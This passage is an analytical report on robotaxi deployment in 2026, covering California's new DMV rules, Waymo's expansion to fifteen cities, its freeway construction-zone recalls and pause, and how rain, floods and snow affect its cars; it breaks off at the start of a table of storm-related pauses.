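California tightened the procedure on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Nearly all the evidence of safety has to come from this safety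 case, because 50,000 miles is only about 3% of the crash-free distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for reported crashes and is very weak evidence by itself.

Some of the launch limits have plausible technical explanations. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs almost five times as much distance to brake from 65 miles an hour as from 30, and its sensors have to recognize obstacles from correspondingly farther away. Cruise's 30-mile-an-hour limit shortened the distance at which its cars had to recognize obstacles, and its weather exclusions kept them out of conditions that degrade cameras and laser sensors.

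Other limits are legal. Waymo can't offer driverless rides in Boston until Massachusetts changes its law, and Nevada limits the number of cars. 商傳媒's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Waymo's Las Vegas launch, says regulators approved up to 8,000 autonomous vehicles for the county over twelve months, with at most 1,000 for Waymo and 5,000 for Tesla. Neither the Massachusetts law nor the Nevada caps depend on how well one company's software drives.

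Companies often choose the size and shape of a service area for commercial reasons. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) reports that critics complain Waymo serves only part of each city, and that the company says it chooses places where demand is high. A company mainly trying to avoid difficulty would probably skip downtown San Francisco and the Las Vegas Strip, which are full of pedestrians, double-parked vehicles and drivers who don't know the area, but also people who pay for taxis. The commercial explanation is more convincing for why service areas include these busy districts than for why early ones left out fast roads.

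### Cruise's expansion and suspension

Cruise expanded its domain quickly and then lost it. In August 2023, the CPUC approved round-the-clock paid service. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 rules let the DMV impose such partial restrictions, including limits on place, speed, hours and weather.

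On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while moving to get out of traffic. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a collision, but the software had not detected that a person was underneath. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, amid allegations that the company had stopped a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in the state, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

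The August incidents came as soon as Cruise entered harder conditions, as a skeptic would predict. But without failure rates per mile from before and after the change, it's hard to tell a drop in performance from a rise in reporting. Cars had already been stopping in traffic lanes at night, as the transportation authority's letter shows, and many more people were there to see it during the day. Cruise was also under intense public scrutiny after the approval.

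The October crash is a better example of the long tail of rare events. No limit on speed, hours or weather would have reliably kept the robotaxi from encountering a person thrown into its lane by another car. The robotaxi then made the injury worse by performing a standard maneuver without correctly perceiving the scene. Cruise left the market partly because regulators lost trust in the company, so its exit is not clear evidence of how well its cars drove.

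### From one metropolitan area to fifteen

Waymo expanded to six areas in a little over five years. According to EVMagz, it opened in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024, then added Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and, in January 2026, Miami.

Waymo launched in its next nine cities in less than seven months. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24, the first time the company had opened several cities at once. Nashville followed on April 7, according to Waymo. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026) announced three more launches on September 1, which brought the total to fourteen cities. *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (Chen, 2026) reported the fifteenth launch on September 14, in an area around the Strip.

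Sources from the fall of 2026 give either 13 or 15 as the number of areas where Waymo operates. Fifteen is the best figure if the Bay Area counts once and invited riders count as the public, since Quartz (2026) named eleven metropolitan areas in July and Waymo added four in September. The lower figure could leave out the two cities where Waymo's website directs riders to Uber's app, or it could include only cities open to everyone, which numbered 13 after three more opened fully on October 14. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, gives 13 areas, prints a table of 14, and then says there are really 15 because San José should count separately from San Francisco.

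Waymo usually opens a city in stages. Its cars first drive there with a specialist behind the wheel. They then drive without one, carrying first employees, then invited members of the public, and finally anyone with the app. The table shows roughly how many months passed between the first public sign of preparation and each later stage.

| City | Start of the count | Driverless | Invited riders | Everyone |
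|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Plan announced, December 2024 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Dallas | Plan announced, July 2025 | 4 to 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Denver | Cars arrived, September 2, 2025 | 10 | 12 | – |
| San Diego | Plan announced, early November 2025 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Las Vegas | Plan announced, November 3, 2025 | 8 | 10 | – |
| Tampa | Plan announced, November 20, 2025 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

For the last four cities, the driverless stage dates from July 8, 2026, when Waymo (2026) said it would "soon begin" driving there without a specialist. The true intervals may be slightly longer, although Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reports that Las Vegas had already gone driverless by then. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the October opening to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but not in Denver or Las Vegas.

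The starting dates are the least reliable data in the table. Denver's is the date the cars arrived, which Axios' *Waymo's self-driving vehicles debut in Denver* (2025) reported at the time. The others are the dates of announcements, and cars may have been collecting data well before then. Waymo's *From the road* (2025), which announced the return to Las Vegas, said the company had visited regularly for years. The eight-month interval for Las Vegas therefore understates how long Waymo had been learning about the city.

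### Rides, cars and square miles

The number of cities Waymo serves is a poor guide to how much it drives in each one. Its weekly paid rides grew from 200,000 in February 2025 to more than 400,000 a year later, when the Associated Press (2026) counted six metropolitan areas. In November 2026, Waymo served fifteen areas and provided over 500,000 paid rides a week. Its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had said in February 2026 that the company was on track for more than one million a week by the end of the year.

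Herger's estimate is much higher, at about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week. Herger starts with 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and assumes that cars in other cities are equally busy. But 1.4 million looks like the total for all of California. State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 4.08 million rides statewide from July to September, including 1.53 million in September. That leaves fewer than 1.3 million a month for July and August. If California's 2,100 or so cars provided 1.4 million rides, the same method applied to 3,800 cars gives about 2.5 million a month, or 580,000 a week, which fits the November figure much better.

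Most rides are still in California, which had about 357,000 a week in September. If the national total was between 500,000 and 600,000, the state supplied roughly 60 to 70 percent. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 18% more than in the previous one, while its rides fell by 3%. Hubbard found that nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard, and suggests that preparing new territory may be one reason. Empty miles still test the driving, but they don't test passenger pickups and drop-offs.

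The September fleet figures, which Herger took from Bloomberg, show how unevenly the cars are spread.

| Area | Cars | Service area, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta and Miami | More than 200 each | About 100 each |
| Nashville and Dallas | About 100 each | 60 and 50 |
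| Orlando and Houston | More than 50 each | 60 and 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego, Tampa | Dozens each | 50 to 60 each |

The service areas add up to about 1,600 square miles, and the three oldest account for half. The eight cities that opened between February and September 1 each had 50 to 60 square miles at the start of fall. Such similar sizes suggest a standard launch plan more than eight separate assessments of where the cars could operate. The late-October expansion added nearly 250 square miles, or about 16%, to the combined area. Lambert reported that coverage on Orlando's east side nearly doubled and that San Diego's area grew north to La Jolla, less than two months after the city's first public rides.

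A small fleet produces evidence slowly. In June, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, very roughly 1,000 per car. At that rate, 50 cars need more than four months to drive a million miles. Denver's service, which opened to riders in September with dozens of cars, had probably not reached a million miles by early December. A company can therefore claim to operate in fifteen cities while most of the statistical evidence still comes from three or four.

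### What the pace does and does not show

Waymo says in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that removing the human specialist, once a technical feat, had become routine. The company still refines its software for new cities where needed, but says that local peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city". That trend, if real, is what we would expect from general driving ability, but Waymo's post gives no count of software changes or local test miles to support it.

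The public dates are a weaker test because a company can launch in new cities more often by preparing more of them at once, even if each one takes as long as before. The pace of openings rose from six in five years to nine in under seven months. If every city needs ten months, a company working on thirteen at a time will open about nine in seven months. Waymo said in February that it was laying the groundwork for service in more than 20 cities.

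In San Francisco, Waymo took more than five years to get from its 2018 driverless testing permit to a service open to everyone. In Tampa, it took 11 months from the announcement. Some of that difference must come from permits, because Florida has nothing like California's sequence of approvals, and some from the immaturity of the whole industry in 2018. Among recent cities, the time from announcement to driverless operation has not fallen steadily. Dallas went driverless within five months, while the four cities in the next group took eight to ten.

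Four cities that started service on the same day show how little the later stages depend on driving skill. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando all received their first public riders on February 24, but Orlando opened to everyone after seven weeks, Dallas after 23, Houston after 25 and San Antonio after 33. Differences in how well the cars were prepared for each city are unlikely to explain such large gaps. San Antonio's delay partly reflects a suspension of service mentioned by 商傳媒. Dallas and Houston apparently just stayed on the invitation system for longer, and the two cities together had about a quarter of a million riders by the time it ended.

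Vehicle supply probably affected the fall launches too. Waymo was introducing the Ojai, an electric van that carries the sixth generation of its driving system. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) reported about 300 in commercial service and listed Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego as upcoming launches. Launches that depend on a new van have to wait for production and sensor testing, even if the software is ready for the city's streets. But the system also had to adapt to new cities and new hardware at once, which is somewhat more impressive than moving an unchanged car to a new city.

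Expanding to new cities takes money, and Waymo has enough to pay for depots, mapping crews and validation teams in a dozen of them. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in September. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wanted to grow its fleet from about 4,000 cars in October to 8,000 by the end of the year.

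Six of the nine areas Waymo opened from February to September are in Texas, Florida or California, states where it already had riders. A seventh is Las Vegas, where Waymo described driving as similar to that in cities it already served. Opening these areas first makes business sense, but a company would also do so if its system transferred well only to familiar conditions.

Nashville and Denver are the two exceptions, and they suggest different conclusions. Nashville went from invited riders to everyone in 11 weeks. Denver took a year from the arrival of the cars to the first public rides, the longest such interval among the four cities that opened in September, and it is the only one of them with regular heavy snow. Denver's official start date may also have been more precise than the others, so part of the gap could come from how the time was counted, and two cities are too few to establish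 the cause.

Still, the system's core driving skills evidently carry over between American cities with mapped streets and mild weather. Waymo could hardly have gone driverless in four cities within eight to ten months, and in five others a few months before that, if its engineers had to teach the system most of its driving again each time. That pace is hard to reconcile with the strongest skeptical view, that each city is a separate engineering project and success in one is almost no evidence of success in the next. Outsiders can't see how much local correction the system needs when it arrives in a new city. The San Diego extension suggests that adding a suburb takes little extra work once a city has a map, a depot and permission.

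### London, Tokyo and the Chinese operators

Cities abroad are a harder test because signs, road markings, driving customs and often the side of the road differ. Waymo brought cars to Tokyo in April 2025, according to California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*, and began adapting its technology to the city's traffic. Seventeen months later, Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* still listed Tokyo as a planned market, along with Munich. In Denver, Waymo opened to public riders 12 months after its cars arrived. We would expect a longer wait in Tokyo if driving ability transfers less well to places that differ more from the original domain, but Japanese approvals and local partnerships could also have caused the delay.

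London is also behind schedule. Waymo had aimed to offer driverless rides to the public there in 2026, but in September Engadget relayed a report that it would probably miss that goal for technical or regulatory reasons. The same forecast applied to Baidu, which works with Lyft in London, and to the British company Wayve, which works with Uber. The three companies differ in their systems and experience, so their shared delay is more likely due to British regulation than to a weakness in any one of them. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Uber and Wayve launched the country's first autonomous rides on September 3, but these presumably had a human on board, given the forecast days earlier.

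Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week for its Apollo Go service in October 2025, roughly the same scale as Waymo at the time. Chinese operators have gone abroad faster than Waymo. WeRide began commercial driverless rides in Abu Dhabi with Uber in November 2025, and Baidu had cars in Abu Dhabi and Dubai by the end of that year. In these cities, systems developed in Chinese traffic have to handle signs in Arabic and English, different lane customs and a different mix of drivers.

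Pony.ai, founded in California but with most of its business in China, moved in the other direction. In October 2021, one of its test cars in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly paper traces the crash to tiny rounding discrepancies that a diagnostic function could wrongly flag as an error in the car's location. The driving system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The fault was in a safety check and had little to do with whether the software could handle American roads. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permission and later allowed it to test again with a safety driver, but Pony.ai eventually shifted its operations out of the state.

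Much like Arizona when Waymo started in Chandler, the Gulf cities have wide modern roads, little rain and governments that want robotaxis. Driverless service there is good evidence that a system can work in another country, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a snowy European city with narrow streets, where the same companies would face a different climate, road layout and set of laws all at once.

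## Freeways: opened, withdrawn, reopened and withdrawn again

When Waymo added freeways in cities where its cars already carried passengers, the main change was the type of road. Freeways therefore show more clearly than new cities whether driving ability carries over to new conditions. Waymo's freeway driving is also well documented, because a federal recall required the company to describe what its software had done wrong.

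### Why the simpler road came later

In ordinary freeway traffic, a car mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) points out in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service*. It seldom meets pedestrians, cyclists or complicated intersections. By 2013, Google's project already had software that could drive on freeways while an employee supervised. The public could not take driverless freeway rides until 2025, five years after it could take them on suburban streets.

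Much of the difficulty is in handling failures. A robotaxi that runs into trouble on a city street can stop where it is, and usually it just blocks a lane. Freeway traffic moving at 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet every second, so a car stopped in a lane is a serious hazard. A freeway robotaxi therefore has to keep driving well for a while after part of it fails. *Waymo is hitting the highway* reports that Waymo's engineers tested what would happen if one of the car's two onboard computers lost all power. The other computer takes over and drives to the nearest exit.

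Mistakes are also more dangerous at speed. Pierre Kreitmann, a principal software engineer at Waymo, said that critical events happen less often on freeways, which leaves fewer chances to expose the system to them and prove that it can handle them. CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway (+ Important Note On Waymo’s Approach)* (2025) quotes these remarks from a TechCrunch report. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human as backup.

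Staying off freeways could make Waymo's trips much slower. Lee describes a race across Phoenix soon after Waymo expanded its service area there in May 2023. A Tesla took Interstate 10 and finished the 21-mile trip in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo car stayed on surface streets and took nearly 55. Waymo had a strong commercial reason to use freeways, so it probably avoided them because it doubted the system's safety there or could not yet demonstrate it.

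### Preparation and launch

In January 2024, Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix. By then, the company had driven millions of freeway miles in cars and heavy trucks with a specialist aboard. Public riders waited another 22 months, during which employees and their guests rode on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

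Waymo also used closed courses and simulation to create events that are rare in ordinary freeway driving. It showed reporters video of its cars handling hydroplaning vehicles, flooding and animals running across the road, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time* also lists construction, aggressive lane-cutting and high-speed impacts among the hazards Waymo said it had studied, so the company had considered freeway construction before it launched.

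Public freeway service began on November 12, 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), Waymo promised access to "a growing number of public riders" and a later expansion to Austin and Atlanta. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that rides were available 24 hours a day, at first to people who had signed up for new features. The cars would take a freeway only when it was "meaningfully faster", and would obey the speed limit except in rare situations. Lee noted that keeping to the limit could make them much slower than surrounding traffic.

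A year later, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of the 13 areas it counted as its own: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). None of the nine cities Waymo opened between February and September 2026 is among them, so the speed of those launches is evidence about driving on roads other than freeways.

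### The spring incidents and the recall

The table gives the sequence of events in 2026.

| Date | On the road | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction closures in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations |
| May 18 | Seven cars entered lanes with active construction in the Bay Area | Waymo stopped freeway rides, then recalled 3,871 vehicles |
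| June 16 to July 29 | Freeway driving resumed from June 25 | Waymo installed new software and reopened freeways to the public from July 29 |
| November 5 | Three cars entered an active closure on US 101 | The California DMV reviewed Waymo's freeway driving |
| November 6 | One car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 | The DMV barred driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets |

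Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In Phoenix, its cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from the one next to it.

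The April restriction attracted much less attention than the later ones, but it matters for judging the fixes because it means Waymo had tried to fix the problem twice by November. Waymo lifted the April restriction after making operational changes meant to improve awareness of freeway closures and the response to them. The Bay Area incidents came only four weeks after the company's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix ones.

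*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's May 19 post about one ride. The passenger wrote that the car went through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. The passenger was frightened, and the recall filing does not describe any single trip in enough detail to check this account.

Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, notified regulators and filed the recall. The recall was the company's second in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The earlier one concerned cars that might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

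Waymo owned all of the recalled robotaxis and updated their software between June 16 and June 29, without sending them to a garage. Until then, keeping the cars off freeways was the interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Regulators thus accepted a smaller operating domain as a temporary substitute for a repair.

### What the software did wrong

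Waymo said in the filing that the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

A car that fails to recognize a construction zone may detect every cone but not that together they close a lane. A car can also recognize the closure and still drive between the cones because its software ranks another hazard as more dangerous. Waymo did not say what the other hazards were. One possibility is that a behavior useful on an open freeway, such as moving away from a slow vehicle, led the cars across the line of cones.

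The main problem was probably working out what the signs and cones meant, or deciding what to do about them, rather than limited sensor range. Waymo's engineers say the sensors can detect objects up to three football fields away, a distance that takes a car more than nine seconds to cover at 65 miles an hour. Trucks and curves can block the view, but a car with a reasonably clear view had time to slow down.

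Mistakes like this one are a problem for the shared-skills argument, because a car can pass between two cones without touching either and still be somewhere it should not be.

The new software recognized freeway construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. It also responded better to emergency vehicles in that situation. Waymo also took operational steps to identify planned closures better and to use remote assistance (advice from a person at a distance) more if a car got into a construction zone.

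The software changes could make the car a better driver, while a better list of closures helps it avoid them and remote assistance adds human judgment. All three are sensible safety measures, but because Waymo introduced them together, outsiders could not have known how much the driving itself had improved, even if the incidents had stopped completely.

### The return and the second withdrawal

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, but public rides did not return until about five weeks later. Holt (2026) reported the restart on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days.

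Waymo was soon expanding again, evidently satisfied that the repair was good enough. When it opened its Dallas service to everyone, it announced that it would soon begin driverless testing on the city's freeways. Austin, which was not among the four cities affected by the May pause, had freeway service by November.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

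The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, one day short of a year after the public launch. The order, which became public on November 17, bars the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state but does not affect service on surface streets. The state's April 2026 rules made this kind of partial restriction possible. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

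None of the published accounts mentions a collision or an injury. Waymo said the encounters on US 101 involved neither, and the recall filing lists neither for the spring incidents. The DMV identified a danger to the construction workers, vehicles and equipment inside the closures.

The pause was still in force on November 20, when Anderson (2026) wrote *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, and no report of a return had appeared by early December. According to Potter, the DMV has given no timetable for its review. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect data on construction zones while public freeway service is paused.

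### Isolated incidents or a recurring hazard

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and described the wider pause as a precaution while it evaluated its performance. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman cited "recurring incursions" that posed an imminent hazard. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, he stressed that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

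Both descriptions can be accurate, because a fault can be rare per mile and still recur often enough to endanger a road crew. Neither side has published the number of freeway closures the cars encountered, which we would need to judge how rare the fault was. The filing and the DMV's statement together describe 16 cases of a car entering a closure. That would be about one in 6,000 if the fleet had encountered 100,000 closures, but an alarming one in 63 if it had encountered 1,000. Human drivers sometimes enter closed construction zones too, so a fair comparison would also require their rate.

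The 16 entries happened on only four dates. Identical cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas human drivers usually differ enough that some notice what others miss. The 16 entries may therefore reflect far fewer than 16 independent failures. That helps Waymo's case that the fault is uncommon, but it also means one misread closure can send several cars toward the same crew before anyone intervenes.

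Scale probably helps explain why a rare fault appeared at all. The first incident in the filing came five months after the public launch, and a small test fleet might have gone much longer without one. But scale doesn't explain why the problem returned after engineers had identified it and changed the software.

The trouble with roadworks is better evidence of a failure to generalize. Waymo had driven for years on city streets, where cones and closed lanes are common, but the recall covered only vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation, and the DMV saw no need to stop the cars on surface streets. Waymo's handling of roadworks, adequate on streets, was apparently inadequate on freeways, where the speeds, layouts and competing hazards are different. The failure was also narrow. Neither the filing nor the DMV's statement mentions trouble with merging, keeping to a lane or following other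 traffic, so much of the ability seems to have transferred.

Waymo's testing also missed a problem with how its cars handled road closures. Rarity is a weaker excuse here than it would be for debris such as a sofa, because road agencies plan many closures in advance and a company can send supervised cars to them night after night. If the cars encountered about 3,000 closures and entered none, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo has not said how many closures its cars encountered in the five weeks before public rides returned, or how closely its simulations resembled the closures the cars had mishandled.

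The public statements don't explain why the three cars entered the closure on US 101. The original defect may have survived the update in some form, which would mainly be a failure of validation. The cars may instead have had a different weakness, which would suggest that construction zones contain many separate problems, consistent with Koopman's heavy-tail argument. Or the closure may have been missing from the information Waymo used to plan routes, which would mean that the service still depended on keeping the cars away from situations they could not handle alone.

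Waymo's filing describes a better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That improvement may not have applied to the traffic break on Interstate 280, since none of the published accounts places it in a construction zone. A human driver takes a closed ramp, a row of cones and a patrol car weaving across the lanes to mean much the same thing, that someone with authority is controlling the road. Waymo's cars had trouble with all three within seven months, whereas a system that had learned this general idea should have improved at all of them together.

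The most likely explanation so far is that part of the cars' street-driving skill did not transfer to freeways, and that Waymo's tests did not show how much was still missing after the repair. This is the clearest example in Waymo's expansion of the pattern skeptics predict, though it involves only one kind of situation on one type of road. A technical account of the November incidents could change that judgment, particularly if it traced them to a simple error in the closure data.

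The DMV's condition for reopening is broader than the defect in the recall. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars recognize and respond safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. On a plain reading, a more complete list of planned closures would not be enough, because the cars would also have to respond correctly to closures missing from the list.

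## Rain, floods, fog and snow

Waymo can choose which roads its cars use, such as by excluding freeways, but a storm can reach any street it serves. Its written operating domain in California has expanded to include all rain and fog, and excludes only widespread snow and ice. Even so, storms and floods interrupted its service in at least seven metropolitan areas in 2026.

### What weather does to sensors, tires and traffic

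Waymo's cars sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Fog scatters both visible light and laser light, so it weakens cameras and lidar together. A lidar pulse has to reach an object and come back. If fog is so thick that only 5% of a beam gets through 100 meters, then 5% of the pulse's light survives the round trip to a car 50 meters away, and only 0.25% if the car is 100 meters away.

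Automotive radar uses waves about four millimeters long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. But radar gives a coarse picture, so it is better at detecting that something is ahead than at identifying it.

| Weather | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Tire grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Low contrast, short range | Loses range; the fog itself reflects some light | Little effect | Slightly lower if the road is damp |
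| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens, spray, glare from wet asphalt | Loses range; a wet road reflects pulses away from the car | Loses some range, because raindrops are about as large as the waves | Lower; at speed, tires can ride up on a film of water |
| Falling snow | Flakes block the view | Flakes can look like small objects | Little effect unless snow cakes on the sensor | Low once snow settles |
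| Snow or ice on the ground | Lane lines and curbs disappear | Snowbanks change the shape of the mapped street | Little effect | Very low |

Even a car with perfect perception can slide if the road has too little grip. The shortest braking distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *μ* is the friction between tire and road. With typical values of *μ*, a car at 40 miles an hour needs about 75 feet to stop on dry asphalt, 105 on wet asphalt, 270 on packed snow and more than 500 on ice. A car that overestimates the grip can therefore leave far too small a gap, even if it measures the distance to the car ahead exactly.

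Other people also behave differently in bad weather. Pedestrians hurry across the street in the rain with their hoods up, and walk in the road when nobody has cleared the snow from the sidewalk. Drivers on a snowy street follow the ruts left by earlier cars, which may not match the painted lanes. A robotaxi that kept to the lanes on its map could be out of line with the other traffic.

### From a wet road to standing water

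Rain can leave a road damp, hide the car ahead, or put a street under three feet of water. A robotaxi can handle a damp road largely by keeping more distance and braking more gently, and a downpour by slowing down and keeping its sensors clean. A flooded street requires a judgment about whether to drive at all.

The depth of floodwater is hard to judge because the surface looks much the same at two inches as at two feet, and the water may hide a curb or an open manhole. About a foot of moving water can carry off a small car. Human drivers estimate the depth from how much of the curb is showing, how high the water reaches on other cars, or how the same road flooded in earlier storms. A robotaxi has one possible advantage, because its detailed 3D map may record the height of the road, which it could compare with the height of the water's edge to estimate the depth. This works only if the map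 is accurate and the floodwater hasn't washed the road away.

A fleet could drive millions of miles in rain and hardly ever meet water deep enough to float a car, so those miles are weak evidence of how it would handle a flood.

### How Waymo validates new weather

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes four steps for extending the system to winter conditions, beginning with understanding those conditions. It describes snow as ranging from a light dusting to a whiteout in the air, and from slush to icy patches on the ground. By then, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

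The second step is to design one system for all conditions, with no separate winter version. Waymo's software classifies the surface as snow, slush, ice or normal road and drives accordingly, adjusting speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Each car also shares what it detects about the weather with the rest of the city's fleet, so if one car slides on an icy bridge, the next could in principle slow down there.

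Waymo then validates the system through road driving, closed courses and simulation. On a closed course, engineers can make a car lose traction on ice repeatedly without endangering anyone. In simulation, they can continue winter testing in summer and create rare events, such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. Finally, Waymo opens the service with rules about when the cars will operate in local conditions, so they may stay off the road in some weather even after validation.

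These steps are sensible, and the second aims directly at general driving ability. But the post gives no pass mark for any condition and no failure rates. The snow mileage is also small. Even 90,000 miles would be less than 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles Waymo cites in the same post, so simulation and closed courses have to supply much of the evidence.

### What the sixth-generation hardware changes

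Waymo presents its sixth-generation driving system as its way to reach cities with harsher weather. Waymo (2024) said the system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and external microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 meters away "in a range of weather conditions". The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and the total number of sensors fell by 42%, according to Electrek. Waymo (2026) announced in February that the system would begin driving without a human aboard and would let the company expand into places with "extreme winter weather".

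The 500-meter range can't apply to every sensor in all weather, because practically no laser light would return from that distance in the fog described above. For winter service, the new cleaning system may matter more than the range. It keeps the sensors clear, partly with heating elements, so that a car doesn't have to pull over because slush has covered a lens.

Having fewer sensors isn't necessarily worse. Tristan Swedish, co-founder of the imaging company Ubicept, said in Gizmodo's *Is Waymo Ready for the Icy Streets of Detroit and Denver?* that adding sensors makes a system more expensive and less reliable because more parts can fail. He was promoting his company's alternative, software that separates light bouncing off fog or snow from light reflected by the road. Still, having three kinds of sensor provides less protection than it appears to if the same fog disables two of them.

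### The San Antonio flood and the recall

Sensing was apparently not the main problem in the accident that led to Waymo's flood recall. On the night of April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* that floodwater had caught another empty Waymo car in the same city about two weeks earlier.

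Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations of its system, so newer sensors alone had not removed the fault. The filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways" and gives no cause. The software may have required stronger evidence before stopping in a fast lane because stopping there is also dangerous. In a later freeway recall, Waymo described a similar conflict between hazards.

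Waymo narrowed its domain on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA's letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), called this an interim remedy and required an amended report once Waymo had a permanent one.

The weakness of the interim remedy soon showed in Atlanta. More than two inches of rain fell there during the afternoon rush hour on May 20, and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo uses flash flood alerts from the National Weather Service to plan its operations, but the car reached the water before the agency had issued one, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. A restriction based on alerts can't protect a car from a flood that comes before the alert,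 so the car's own judgment has to be good enough in those cases.

Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery, although the storm held up "a handful" of others. Waymo had a few hundred cars at most in the city, so many of them evidently got through the storm or stayed out of the water. The number of cars that encountered a flooded street and handled it correctly would be a much better measure, but Waymo hasn't published it.

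### Pauses from Phoenix to San Francisco

The table lists the main interruptions that floods or storm forecasts caused.

| Start | Place | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
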